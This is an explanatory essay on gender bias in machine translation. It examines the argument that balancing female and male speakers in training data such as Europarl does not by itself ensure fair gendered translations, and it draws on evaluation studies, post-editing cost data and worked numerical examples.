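# Why balancing speaker gender in training data does not ensure fair gender representation in machine translation

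## The proposal to balance speakers and the argument against it

To say "I'm happy" in French, a man says "Je suis heureux" and a woman says "Je suis heureuse", because French adjectives agree in gender with the person they describe. English adjectives don't change with gender, so a machine translation system translating "I'm happy" into French has to choose a gender that the English sentence doesn't specify.

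A human translator who didn't know the speaker's gender would look for it elsewhere, perhaps in the speaker's name or an earlier paragraph. When Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way (2019) studied the problem in *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation*, most systems translated one sentence at a time and produced whichever form was statistically more likely. Their baseline system gave the masculine "je suis heureux" for a woman's words. Researchers call this tendency toward masculine forms the masculine default, and it can persist even when the text makes clear that the person is a woman.

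In 2014 the historian of science Londa Schiebinger described how a commercial system had repeatedly referred to her as "he" in a translated interview. She attributed this to "he" being more common on the web. *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) quotes her account of raising the problem with Google and several language-processing experts, who listened for about 20 minutes and answered, "We can fix that!" If the problem comes from word frequencies in the training data, changing those frequencies would seem to fix it, and the simplest way to change them is to give women and men equal shares of the speech in the data.

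### Languages that mark gender differently

How often a system faces such a choice depends on the two languages. In their survey *Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2021), Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues sort languages into three groups. Genderless languages, such as Finnish and Turkish, express gender only in a few basic words, like those for "sister" and "brother". Notional gender languages, such as English and Danish, also have gendered pronouns and a few gendered nouns, like "actress". In grammatical gender languages, such as French, Italian, Spanish and Arabic, every noun belongs to a class, and articles, adjectives and some verb forms change to match it. For example, "he is a good friend" shows gender once in English, not at all in Turkish ("O iyi bir arkadaş") and several times in Spanish, where "un buen amigo" becomes "una buena amiga" if the friend is a woman. Words that show masculine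 or feminine gender, either by their ending or by which word is chosen, are called gender-marked forms.

Gygax, Elmiger and colleagues (2019), in *A Language Index of Grammatical Gender Dimensions*, prefer to sort languages into five groups by grammatical gender, which leaves room for in-between cases such as Dutch and Norwegian. They also describe the masculine generic, as when French uses the masculine "lecteurs" for a mixed group of readers or for readers whose gender is unknown. French speakers of any gender therefore use masculine forms, which weakens the link between a speaker's gender and the forms they use.

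The difficulty also arises with languages other than French. Finnish "hän" means both "he" and "she". Savoldi and colleagues reported in their 2025 review that in February 2025, DeepL and Google Translate both translated "Hän on lääkäri. Hän on sairaanhoitaja" as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse".

### Training pairs, text and speech

Dedicated translation systems learn from training pairs, each made up of a source sentence, or a recording of one, and its translation. A much-used source of these pairs is *Europarl* (Koehn, 2005), a collection of European Parliament debates. Koehn took the debates from the parliament's website, matched them by topic across languages, split them into sentences and paired sentences of similar length, in order, within short paragraphs. The page for the 2012 release, *European Parliament Proceedings Parallel Corpus 1996-2011* (2012), lists just over two million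 French-English pairs.

One detail of this procedure matters a good deal here. Koehn's document files give the name of each speaker, but the sentence-by-sentence files do not, because Koehn stripped the mark-up out. A system may thus find "happy" opposite "heureux" in one place and opposite "heureuse" in another, with nothing on the English side to account for the difference. All it can pick up is which form is commoner and which neighbouring words go with each. (Vanmassenhove and colleagues put the missing information back as a gender tag, a label at the start of the sentence.)

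In speech translation, the speaker's voice can also be a clue to gender. The older method, a cascade, transcribes the recording with one program and translates the transcript with another, so the translation program has no access to the voice. Direct speech translation goes from audio to text in the other language without a transcript, so it can use the sound of the voice. Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues (2020), in *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems*, tested both kinds of model on English sentences in which only the speaker's identity settles the gender. When translating into Italian, their text translation model got 16% of the feminine words right and 88% of the masculine ones. A direct system trained partly on that model's output got 34% and 80% right. The voice helps, but the direct system still used the masculine for women about two times in three. Voice is also a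 poor guide to gender for some people, including children, some transgender speakers and people with vocal impairments.

### Who speaks in the data

The proposal is based on data from Europarl, where men produced roughly two sentences for every one by women. According to the 2021 survey, women uttered only 30% of the sentences. The original count, by Vanmassenhove and colleagues, was slightly higher, between 32% and 33% in each of the ten language pairs they examined. In the English–French data, men produced 67.39% of the sentences.

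The Europarl files contain speakers' names but not their gender, so someone had to establish the gender of several thousand politicians before counting the women and men. Rabinovich, Mirkin and colleagues (2016), in *Personalized Machine Translation*, did most of this work. They listed 3,586 members of the parliament and found the gender of 2,618 in Wikidata, a public database that people edit by hand. For another 860, they used software that guesses gender from a first name and country, software that guesses it from an official photograph, or both. They labelled the last 108 by hand. In total, they identified 947 women (26%) and 2,639 men, with an estimated accuracy of 99.88%. Vanmassenhove and Hardmeier (2018), in *Europarl Datasets with Demographic Speaker Information*, then attached these labels to sentences in 20 language pairs.

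That count is accurate by its own standard, but for nearly a quarter of the members the standard is a stranger's judgement of a name or a face. Gaido and colleagues used a different standard for MuST-C, a corpus of TED talks and their translations. They read each speaker's TED profile and recorded the pronouns in it, reasoning that these show how the person accepts being referred to. They found 1,569 talks by men and 725 by women.

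The imbalance in Europarl reflects the makeup of the European Parliament, not an accident of sampling. The corpus runs from 1996 to 2011, and women held 26% of the seats after the 1994 election and 35% after the 2009 election (European Parliament, 2024). The 2021 survey treats this as a case of historical inequality passing directly into training data.

### Ways to balance

Speaker balancing means selecting, adding or reweighting data until women and men account for equal shares of the speakers or of the speech. The English–Italian part of the TED corpus has 178,841 segments by men and 71,877 by women. Balancing these segments would require discarding 106,964 of the men's, adding as many by women, or giving each woman's segment about 2.5 times the weight of a man's.

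The crudest method is to keep all the women's segments and an equally large random sample of the men's. This gives perfect balance but discards 106,964 training pairs, or 43% of the total. Collecting new data avoids the loss, but someone would have to find and translate 106,964 more segments by women, about one and a half times as many as the corpus has now. Repeating the women's segments takes less work. The system then sees each of them about two and a half times for every time it sees a man's. Reweighting has much the same effect. During training a system adjusts itself to reduce its errors, and multiplying the errors on women's segments by 2.5 makes them count as much in total as the errors on men's. Neither repeating nor reweighting adds new sentences, so the system still learns nothing from women beyond what those in the corpus already said. Gaido and colleagues tried both discarding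 and repeating, in systems that also received the speaker's gender as an input.

Balancing speakers by gender requires knowing who is speaking. This is feasible for a parliament or a lecture series, but much harder for the large language models that now do a growing share of translation. These models learn mostly from text in single languages, in enormous and often undisclosed quantities, and much web text has no identifiable speaker. In a 2025 review, Savoldi and colleagues found that large language models still default to masculine forms. Half of the 2024 papers they covered worked on such models.

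### The argument of 2021

In two sentences of their 2021 survey, Savoldi and colleagues argue against relying on balance. They write that biased representations are "not merely quantitative, but also qualitative", so simple remedies, such as equalising the number of female and male speakers in a corpus, "do not ensure a fairer representation of gender" in the translations. Quantitative bias means unequal numbers of women and men, or of feminine and masculine forms. Qualitative bias lies in the roles, traits and contexts with which texts describe women and men, whatever their numbers.

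This is an inference. The passage reports no experiment of its own and cites none in which anyone balanced the speakers and looked at the translations. What stands behind it is linguistic evidence from the preceding section of the survey, for instance a corpus search by the linguist Suzanne Romaine that turned up 155 phrases of the type "lady doctor" or "woman doctor" and only 14 of "male doctor". That is good evidence about how people write. It does not by itself show what a translation system will do once its speakers are equal in number. To get from the one to the other, the argument needs four premises:

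1. Fair output has several parts, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.
2. A count of speakers touches few of those parts.
3. Equal numbers leave the portrayal of women and men unchanged.
4. Models do not simply reproduce the shares in their training data.

The survey describes three harms that a fair system would avoid: making women less visible, stereotyping them, and serving them worse, as when a woman has to correct the masculine forms in her translated biography. A system can reduce one of these harms while causing another. For example, a system that makes every hairdresser a woman produces more feminine forms, but does so by applying a stereotype.

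Balancing the number of female and male speakers should affect only some gendered forms, because the speaker, the person who says or writes the sentence, is not always the referent, the person a word refers to. *Gender in Danger?* (Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with "I am a good teacher" and "he/she is a good teacher". The speaker's gender decides the form only in the "I" sentence. "My mum was born in Mumbai" takes a feminine participle in Italian whoever says it. Even "I" may refer to someone other than the speaker. Librispeech, a large collection of recorded audiobooks, has a balanced set of female and male speakers, but Gaido and colleagues point out that they are narrators reading books aloud.

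The Finnish example, translated as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse", contains one man and one woman, so counting men and women would not reveal a problem. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (Vanmassenhove, 2024) gives a similar French pair, in which "you are beautiful" is translated as feminine and "you are smart" as masculine. Adding women speakers would change these portrayals if women describe women and men differently from the way men do. If women in parliament also mostly say "he" of ministers and "she" of nurses, adding their speeches adds more of the same associations. The claim that women and men speak differently in this respect is empirical and could turn out to be partly false.

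Even if balancing made feminine and masculine forms equally common in the training data, the translations might still be skewed, because a system need not reproduce the proportions in its data. A system that always produces the likelier form would use it every time, even if it made up only two-thirds of the uses in the data. Real systems, however, do not follow the majority word by word. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) found that in MuST-C the masculine form made up on average about 70% of the uses of terms referring to the speaker, yet none of the speech translation models in the study closely followed the share for each individual term. It is hard to find out what they follow instead, because standard tests mostly check whether the gender in the translation matches the source. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) argues that such a check cannot distinguish a model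 that used the context from one that fell back on a stereotype.

### "Does not ensure" and "does not help"

The 2021 sentence claims that balancing does not ensure fair output, but balancing could still make output fairer. Showing that balancing is useless would require different evidence. Suppose balancing raised a system's accuracy on feminine words from 34% to 50%, but the system still translated doctors as male and nurses as female. That result would show that balancing helps, while also supporting the claim that it does not ensure fair output.

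The survey uses the word "fairer", not "fair". An incomplete improvement is enough to show that balancing does not ensure *fair* output, but showing that it does not ensure *fairer* output requires a case where balancing brought no improvement or made things worse. The first claim is easy to establish because hardly any single change to a dataset guarantees fairness. Much of the interest therefore lies in how large the gains are and where they stop.

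Vanmassenhove, who worked on the original Europarl count, calls balancing the data for male and female gender a "somewhat viable option" in many cases, and writes that it might help systems get the gender right where the sentence states it. Her example is "my husband is a kindergarten teacher", which Google Translate translated into Dutch with "kleuterjuf", a word for a female teacher. But she adds that where the source leaves the gender open, a system that gives a single answer will still do so after balancing, even though both the masculine and feminine French translations of a sentence like "I'm happy" are correct.

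## What fair gender representation in a translation means

A system might have to translate four sentences into Spanish: "The doctor said she was late", "The doctor said he was late", "The nurse said she was late" and "The nurse said he was late". If the pronoun refers to the doctor or the nurse, it determines whether the translation should use "la doctora" or "el doctor", "la enfermera" or "el enfermero". One bad system might ignore the pronouns and always use the masculine. Another might ignore them and make every doctor a man and every nurse a woman.

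| | Always masculine | Male doctors, female nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine forms produced | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Women translated correctly | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Men translated correctly | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Stereotypical roles correct | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Counter-stereotypical roles correct | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The system that makes every doctor male and every nurse female looks fair by two measures, because it produces as many feminine forms as masculine ones and gets women's gender right as often as men's. But it gets every female doctor and male nurse wrong. The all-masculine system never gets a woman's gender right, yet it is equally accurate on stereotypical and counter-stereotypical roles. So anyone who claims that balanced data make translation fairer has to say which of these measures should improve.

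A correct translation often contains unequal numbers of feminine and masculine forms. If an article is about nine male directors and one female director, a correct translation will contain mostly masculine forms, and a system that evened them out would mistranslate it. Counting forms is useful mainly when the test sentences mention as many women as men, or when they leave gender open. When the source makes the gender clear, researchers usually measure gender accuracy, the share of gender-marked words that carry the correct gender.

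### When the source leaves gender open

A system could translate all four sentences correctly and still have a problem with "The doctor was late". Measuring accuracy wouldn't reveal this, because "el doctor" and "la doctora" are both correct. If the system picks the masculine every time, each translation is defensible, and the absence of women is visible only across many sentences.

One remedy is to show both versions, which Google Translate already did for some inputs when Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer tested it for *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2019). Another is to avoid gender altogether. Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, give the example of "pensioners" in a European Parliament debate. The official Italian translation has the masculine "i pensionati", while a professional translator's neutral version has "le persone pensionate",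 or "pensioned people". (The adjective is feminine there only because "persona" is a feminine noun, whoever the people are.)

Gender-neutral wording suits some sentences but changes the meaning of others. The translators also had to neutralise "we women are those who suffer most in war zones", and one Italian version replaced "we women" with "people like me". A system that neutralised every sentence would treat women and men equally, but only because it would mention neither.

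The speaker of a first-person sentence usually knows which gendered form is right. "I bought this" has no gender in English, but in Russian a woman writes "kupila" and a man "kupil". In *Did I (she) or I (he) buy this?*, Popović, Lapshinova-Koltunski and Göldner had three large language models translate Amazon reviews into two Slavic languages and found that a specific instruction in the prompt reduced the gender bias. A fair translation uses the form the reviewer would use, and a system can be sure of that form only if someone supplies it.

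Some people use neither feminine nor masculine forms for themselves. Neutral wording avoids misgendering them but doesn't make them visible, so some prefer new pronouns or word endings. Balancing the data between women and men doesn't account for this group. Gaido and colleagues found TED speakers whose profiles used "they", but left them out of the training data because there were so few and the human translations hadn't used neutral forms.

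### Harm to people, and what it costs

Two of the harms in the 2021 survey, making women less visible and stereotyping them, are representational because they damage how a group appears. Serving women worse is an allocational harm, where a group gets less of something useful, such as money or a service that works. The distinction isn't firm. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* classifies under-representing women in male-dominated professions as an allocational harm.

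Most research infers these harms from the text. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 105 papers on gender in machine translation and found that only 24 involved people in assessing bias, 18 of them to evaluate the output. So they set out to measure how a biased translation harms someone who needs a text about herself, such as a biography.

The researchers ran English sentences through Google Translate and had people correct each translation twice, once to describe a woman and once to describe a man. Nobody edited the same sentence both ways. Each person did equal amounts of feminine and masculine editing, in varying order, without knowing what the study was about. The 88 participants were 74 professional translators and 14 high-school students. The six experiments each used 250 sentences, some from Wikipedia biographies and some from TED talks.

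| Target language and text | Hours, feminine | Hours, masculine | Sentences changed, feminine | Sentences changed, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, biographies, gender stated | 2:58 | 2:11 | 142 | 83 |
| Italian, talks, first person | 2:33 | 1:27 | 226 | 58 |
| Italian, biographies, gender open | 2:38 | 0:57 | 243 | 70 |
| Spanish, biographies, gender open | 2:13 | 1:13 | 242 | 93 |
| German, biographies, gender open | 2:12 | 0:30 | 228 | 40 |
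| Italian, biographies, gender open (students) | 2:08 | 0:29 | 242 | 38 |

On average, the feminine versions took 2 hours 27 minutes to edit and the masculine ones 1 hour 8 minutes. The gap was smallest where the English stated the gender, but even there the feminine versions took 36% longer. The students' figures may be the best measure of the bias, because the students changed little except the gendered words, while the professionals also improved the translation in other ways. Where the English left gender open, a masculine translation was not an error, but the extra work still fell on women.

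The researchers also calculated the price of the editing in the three Italian experiments with professionals. They assumed a common pricing scheme, in which a translator earns 35% of the full word rate if the text needs fewer than 10 edits per 100 words, and 40% if it needs between 10 and 20. The feminine versions needed 10.92 edits per 100 words and the masculine ones 4.60. For 5,629 words, the feminine version would therefore cost €202.63 and the masculine version €177.30, a difference of 14%. The exact difference depends heavily on the pricing scheme, because the feminine figure is just above the 10-edit threshold. If the translator charges a flat rate, both versions cost the customer €177.30 and the translator isn't paid for the extra work. The gap would also be smaller in ordinary text, since the researchers chose only sentences that mention people in a gendered way.

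### How the standard tests work

WinoMT, a test introduced by Stanovsky and colleagues, includes the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation." "Her" refers to the doctor, so a Spanish translation should use "la doctora". The biased translation they show uses "el doctor" and "la enfermera", which makes the doctor a man. The nurse's gender is unknown and doesn't affect the score.

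WinoMT has 3,888 sentences like this, almost all split evenly between women and men. They are also split between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical roles, based on US employment statistics. Scoring requires no human translation. One program matches the English word to its counterpart in the output, and another identifies the gender from the article or the ending. The results are an overall accuracy and the gaps between men and women and between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical roles. Both gaps are differences in F1. The F1 score for women, for example, falls when a system misses women or translates men as women.

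The automatic scoring is fairly reliable. It agreed with native speakers on 87% of a sample, and the native speakers agreed with each other on 90%. But some items have no good answer. Stanovsky and colleagues note, for example, that Spanish "sastre" (tailor) has no feminine form.

The 2019 scores are now mostly of historical interest. Google Translate got 53.1% right in Spanish and 39.6% in Italian, and the best result for any commercial system was Microsoft's 74.1% in German. Adding "pretty" before the women's occupations and "handsome" before the men's raised Google's score in Spanish to 63.5%. The pronoun already indicated the gender, so this improvement suggests that one stereotype offset another.

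WinoMT's sentences are artificial, but MuST-SHE, the test introduced in *Gender in Danger?*, uses real ones from TED talks, about a thousand for each language pair. In roughly half of them, the correct gender depends on who is speaking, as in "I was born and brought up in Mumbai". If the speaker is a woman, the correct Italian translation is "Sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai". Each item includes a deliberately wrong translation that differs only in the gender-marked words, in this case "Sono nato e cresciuto a Mumbai".

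A system may use other words altogether, so *Test Suites Task* (2023), which describes a later edition of MuST-SHE, separates two figures. Term coverage is the share of the marked words that the system produces in either gender. Gender accuracy is the share of those words that are in the correct gender. Suppose a system translates the woman's sentence as "Sono nato e ho vissuto a Mumbai" ("I was born and lived in Mumbai"). It has produced one of the two marked words, "nato", so coverage is 50%. That word is in the wrong gender, so accuracy is 0%. An accuracy below 50% over the whole test means the system gets the gender wrong more often than right. A neutral rewording does not count towards coverage, so it does not affect accuracy.

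Developers usually judge translation systems by general quality scores, which gender errors barely affect. The best-known score, BLEU, counts the short runs of words that a translation shares with a human one. It penalizes using the masculine "nato" for the feminine "nata" no more than using a harmless synonym. Even in MuST-SHE, where every sentence contains at least one gender-marked word, these make up only about 2,000 of the 30,000 words. In *Gender in Danger?*, an Italian system scored 24.1 BLEU points against the correct translations and 22.4 against versions with every gender-marked word wrong. A variant that also received the speaker's gender got 48% of the marked words right instead of 41%, yet its BLEU score was slightly lower, at 23.8.

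BLEU was also a poor measure of the extra work in the post-editing study. The difference between the feminine and masculine BLEU scores for a sentence correlated only weakly with the difference in edits (−0.19) and in time (−0.18). Newer metrics may also be biased. In *GAMBIT+*, Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues (2025) built a set of test sentences to check for gender bias in metrics that estimate translation quality.

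### Results from 2025 and 2026

Large language models do better than older systems on some of these measures. In *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025), which uses a German version of WinoMT, GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate system in every language pair and Google Translate was the weakest overall. Errors did not always follow the stereotype, and in the Romance languages Amazon Translate leaned strongly towards counter-stereotypical roles.

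A system can also improve on one measure without improving on another. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) reports English–Italian WinoMT scores for Llama 2, a general-purpose model, and TowerInstruct, a descendant of Llama 2 with extra training on translation and on following instructions. Both are small by current standards. Llama 2 gave the correct gender for 81% of the men and 23% of the women, while TowerInstruct did so for 73% of the men and 52% of the women. The gap between men and women therefore fell from 58 points to 21, partly because TowerInstruct did worse on men. But the gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical roles barely changed, from 25 points to 26.

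*Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) proposed a stricter score, minimal pair accuracy, which gives credit only when a model gets both the "he" and the "she" version of a sentence right. This excludes answers that are right only because they match a stereotype. TowerInstruct got both versions right for 37% of the pairs and Llama 2 for 13%. When the researchers replaced "he" and "she" with "they", so that the English gave no clue to gender, 75% of TowerInstruct's gendered forms and 85% of Llama 2's were masculine.

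Larger and newer models have the same masculine default. Basque, like Finnish, is a genderless language, so a sentence about a housekeeper usually doesn't indicate whether the person is a woman. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) tested 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate, on 1,827 Basque sentences about occupations. All of the systems translated the sentences into Spanish, and all but one also translated them into French. Every system favoured masculine forms. *ConGA* (2026) also found a masculine default in large language models translating from English into Italian.

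Murillo and colleagues compared the translations with employment figures for the Basque Country. Women make up 96.5% of housekeepers there, but the systems used the masculine form about 24 times as often as men's share of the job would predict. "Nurse" was the only occupation that several models consistently translated as feminine. GPT-5 followed the employment figures most closely in Spanish, though the correlation was only moderate (0.49).

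Whether a translation should match the gender ratio of the workforce is debatable. A system that made 96 or 97 of every 100 housekeepers female would reflect who does the job, but it would also repeat the stereotype and still be guessing each person's gender. The systems' actual output is harder to defend, because making most housekeepers men neither matches the workforce nor treats the two genders equally.

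Asking a model for neutral wording doesn't reliably produce it. Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues tested five openly available models on translation from English into Italian, Spanish, German and Greek. Their test, mGeNTE, has 1,500 sentences per language, half of which state a gender. The models had to label each sentence as gendered or neutral and then translate it accordingly. They labelled the sentences well, with average scores between 0.88 and 0.94 out of 1, and consistently used the correct gender where the English stated it. But they often gave gendered translations of sentences they had labelled as neutral. Neutral translation was least successful in Italian and Greek. Adding guidelines and a description of the translator's role to the prompt helped, especially with the larger models.

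Translation systems have even more difficulty with forms that include non-binary people. *GENDEROUS* (Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems, 2025) includes test sentences with "their", which can refer to a non-binary person or to someone whose gender is unknown. *FairTranslate* (2025) tests translation from English into French, with masculine, feminine and inclusive forms for occupations. Mistral-7B and Llama 3.3 70B produced no inclusive forms for occupations, and prompting them differently only made their feminine forms rarer.

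## What a count of speakers measures and what it misses

Women said roughly 30% of the sentences in Europarl. That figure doesn't reveal how many of the people mentioned in the debates were women, or how many of the words in the translations are feminine. Anyone who wants to predict the effect of balancing needs four separate figures:

1. the share of sentences that women say or write
2. the share of the people mentioned who are women
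3. the share of gender-marked forms that are feminine
4. the share of women's references to themselves that the translation puts in the feminine

These invented sentences from a parliament, with Italian translations, show how the four can come apart.

| English and Italian | Speaker | Person described | Gender-marked forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I went to Brussels" / "Sono andata a Bruxelles" | Woman | Herself | Feminine |
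| "I went to Brussels" / "Sono andato a Bruxelles" | Woman | Herself | Masculine |
| "My colleagues Marco and Luca were tired" / "I miei colleghi Marco e Luca erano stanchi" | Woman | Two men | Masculine |
| "The members were tired" / "I deputati erano stanchi" | Woman | Women and men | Masculine |
| "I voted against" / "Ho votato contro" | Woman | Herself | None |
| "My colleague Anna was tired" / "La mia collega Anna era stanca" | Man | A woman | Feminine |

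Women say five of the six sentences, but only two of the translations contain feminine forms, and one of those translates the man's sentence. The mistranslation with "andato" does more damage than a missing sentence would, because it teaches the system to use the masculine for a woman. "I voted against" raises the count of women speakers without adding any gendered form, since the Italian participle doesn't change after "ho". Such sentences are common. *Improving Gender Translation Accuracy with Filtered Self-Training* (Choubey, Currey and colleagues, 2021) reports that over 90% of the English sentences in the training data it examined did not refer specifically to women or to men.

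The correct translation can also depend on the gender of the person addressed. "Are you tired?" is "Sei stanca?" in Italian if the person addressed is a woman, regardless of the speaker's gender. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (2020) distinguishes bias in speaking about someone, to someone and as someone, and a count of speakers covers only the last of these.

In Europarl, words for people are feminine less often than the speakers are women. Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias*, had GPT-4-turbo pick out the nouns and pronouns that refer to people in 1,000 random sentences from the Spanish side of the corpus. It found 541 masculine words and 136 feminine ones, so about 20% were feminine. A second sample gave almost the same result. (On 100 sentences that the researchers had labelled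 by hand, the model got 89% of the words right.)

Part of the difference comes from masculine generics, because the method counts "doctores" as masculine even when some of the doctors are women. The method also leaves out adjectives, so it misses forms like a woman's "estoy cansada" ("I'm tired"), which more women speakers would add. The 20% therefore mainly describes the nouns used for people in the debates, and it may understate the share of feminine forms overall.

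The English side of the same 1,000 sentences contained only 55 words from a short list of gendered words, such as "he", "her" and "woman", while the Spanish side contained 677 words for people. A system learning from these pairs has to infer the gender of most of the Spanish words from something other than those English words.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a corpus has 150,000 gender-marked forms that refer to people, and that women and men use these forms equally often. Speakers refer to themselves in 50,000 of them and to a third person in the other 100,000. The third person is a woman in 40% of the cases where the speaker is a woman and 25% of the cases where the speaker is a man.

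| Feminine forms | 30% women speakers | 50% women speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Women referring to themselves | 15,000 | 25,000 |
| Women referring to other women | 12,000 | 20,000 |
| Men referring to women | 17,500 | 12,500 |
| Total | 44,500 (29.7%) | 57,500 (38.3%) |
| Total if half of women's self-references become masculine in translation | 37,000 (24.7%) | 45,000 (30.0%) |

Balancing the speakers adds 13,000 feminine forms, 10,000 of which are women's references to themselves. The feminine share of third-person forms rises only from 29.5% to 32.5%. Some of the men's sentences referred to women, and replacing them with women's sentences removes those references.

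If half of women's self-references are mistranslated as masculine, balancing achieves much less. The feminine share rises from 24.7% to 30%, about where the correctly translated corpus started. Only a quarter of all self-references are feminine, even though women now do half of the talking. A 50% error rate is probably far too high for professional translators, but it is more plausible for machine translations.

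The same calculation works for other values. If *s* is the share of speech by women and *c* is the share of their self-references that the translation puts in the feminine, the feminine share of all forms is

F = ⅓ × *c* × *s* + ⅔ × (0.25 + 0.15 × *s*)

With correct translations (*c* = 1), each ten-point increase in women's share of the speech raises the feminine share of forms by 4.3 points, 3.3 from self-reference and 1.0 from mentions of other people. Women would have to do 77% of the talking for half of the forms to be feminine. If half of their self-references were mistranslated, only 43% of forms would be feminine even if women did all the talking.

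The result depends heavily on how much people talk about themselves. If self-references made up two-thirds of the forms instead of one-third, balancing would add 14.3 points rather than 8.7. Speaker balancing should therefore have a larger effect on a collection of personal talks or letters than on a collection of news reports.

### Whom women and men mention

The 15-point difference between women and men in the example is a guess, but researchers have measured real differences. Volunteers for the Global Media Monitoring Project record who appears in the news on one day every five years. On 6 May 2025, they recorded 58,563 people across 94 countries. *Who Makes the News?* (Macharia, Dueñas Guzmán and Molina, 2025) reports that women were 29% of the people in print, radio and television stories by women, and 24% in stories by men. On news websites, the gap was wider, at nine points.

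The project's earlier rounds show what happened as more women became reporters. Between 2000 and 2025, women's share of the reporters in print, radio and television rose from 31% to 42%, and their share of the people in the news rose from 18% to 26%. But in 2000 the gap between female and male reporters was only six points (24% against 18%). At that gap, an 11-point change in who reports would have added about 0.7 points by itself. Most of the rise came from reporters of both genders covering more women. By 2025, men featured women as often as women reporters had in 2000. (Having more women in the newsroom may have influenced the men, which this calculation can't detect.)

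A story's topic makes more difference to the share of women in it than the reporter's gender does. In 2025, women were 36% of the people in science and health stories, 22% in political stories and 15% in sports stories. Women wrote 17% of the sports stories, so some of the five-point gap between stories by women and stories by men may reflect which stories they were assigned. This matters mainly to someone who balances a corpus within each topic, because simply adding more stories by women also brings in the topics they cover.

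Balancing the speakers in parliamentary debates would also change the topics. *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (2026) compared the topics of women's and men's speeches in 28 European parliaments. In most of the countries, women spoke proportionally more about health, social welfare and education, while men spoke more about transport, economics and defence. A larger share of speeches by women would therefore mean more text about health and less about defence. This could add feminine forms by adding mentions of nurses, without adding any mentions of female ministers.

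In fiction the author's gender makes a larger difference. Nagaraj and Kejriwal (2022), in *Robust Quantification of Gender Disparity in Pre-Modern English Literature*, used software to find the named characters in 2,426 books from between 1800 and 1950. On average, 21% of the characters in men's books were female, compared with 36% in women's. Only 14 of the 142 authors in their source collection were women, so the second figure rests on few writers. (Their pronoun counts are harder to use, because the overall figure of 74% masculine is higher than the figures for both men's and women's books.)

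Underwood, Bamman and Lee (2018), in *The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction*, found a similar pattern in a much larger collection, of 104,000 works. Women accounted for a quarter to a third of the words describing characters in books by men, and much closer to half in books by women. The gap remained stable for two centuries. Stuhler (2024), in *The gender agency gap in fiction writing (1850 to 2010)*, draws on this research to conclude that male characters are so common at least partly because so many authors are men. But Underwood and colleagues also found that female characters became less prominent between 1850 and 1960 even in books by women, so the number of women authors can't explain the whole decline.

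The widest gap is in Facebook posts, where about 70% of the "he" and "she" pronouns men use are masculine, against 48% for women, according to *400 years of referential inequality*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. The post also quotes a researcher who found a similar difference in English letters from 1600 to 1800.

The last two columns of this table show how women's share of the people mentioned would change if women's share of a corpus's authors rose from 30% to 50%, assuming that women mention as many people as men do.

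| Women's share of | In texts by women | In texts by men | With 30% women authors | With 50% women authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in print and broadcast news | 29% | 24% | 25.5% | 26.5% |
| Characters in older fiction | 36% | 21% | 25.5% | 28.5% |
| Pronouns on Facebook | 52% | 30% | 36.6% | 41.0% |

Balancing helps in every row, but by at most 4.4 points, and women remain a minority of the people mentioned. Parliamentary debates and news, which supply much of the training data for translation, probably resemble the first row more than the third.

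### The case for counting speakers

Speaker balancing is well suited to first-person forms. If a system produces "sono andato" for women because "sono andata" is rare in its training data, the obvious fix is to add more correctly translated sentences in which women talk about themselves, and speaker labels make these easier to find. Counting speakers also takes comparatively little work where a corpus already records their names, whereas counting the people mentioned means examining every sentence.

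The worked example may underestimate the benefit. A 2021 survey by Savoldi and colleagues cites research in which women used more first-person pronouns than men. The linguist Hans-Jörg Schmid describes claims that women talk more about people and past events, and points out that such talk contains more pronouns and past-tense verbs. Many Italian past-tense verbs agree with their subject in gender, so a thousand sentences by women might contain more gendered forms than a thousand by men. But Schmid also notes that the differences could simply reflect the topic, in which case they might shrink or vanish in a parliament where everyone is debating the same law.

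Another argument for including more women speakers is that it exposes the system to the way women write. Hovy, Bianchi and Fornaciari (2020), in *You Sound Just Like Your Father*, tested whether translation changes how male or female a writer sounds. They took about 400 customer reviews in each of five languages, with almost equal numbers by women and men, and translated them into or out of English with Google Translate, Bing and DeepL. For each language, they trained a program to predict a reviewer's gender from strings of two to six characters, then compared its predictions for the original reviews with those for the translations.

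| Reviews attributed to women | Original | Google | Bing | DeepL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 48% | 37% | 35% | 35% |
| Italian to English | 47% | 37% | 43% | 36% |
| Dutch to English | 49% | 47% | 47% | 44% |
| French to English | 47% | 49% | 48% | 49% |
| English to German | 49% | 59% | 58% | 58% |
| English to Italian | 49% | 45% | 44% | 41% |
| English to Dutch | 49% | 40% | 43% | 40% |
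| English to French | 49% | 49% | 52% | 54% |

On average, writers sounded more male in translation. They also sounded older, mainly because the programs placed too many of them in their fifties. Hovy and colleagues think biased training data is the most likely reason. In an article from Bocconi University, Hovy compares a system trained on such data to a child raised in a village of middle-aged men, who would sound weird to everyone else. If biased data is the cause, more text by women should help.

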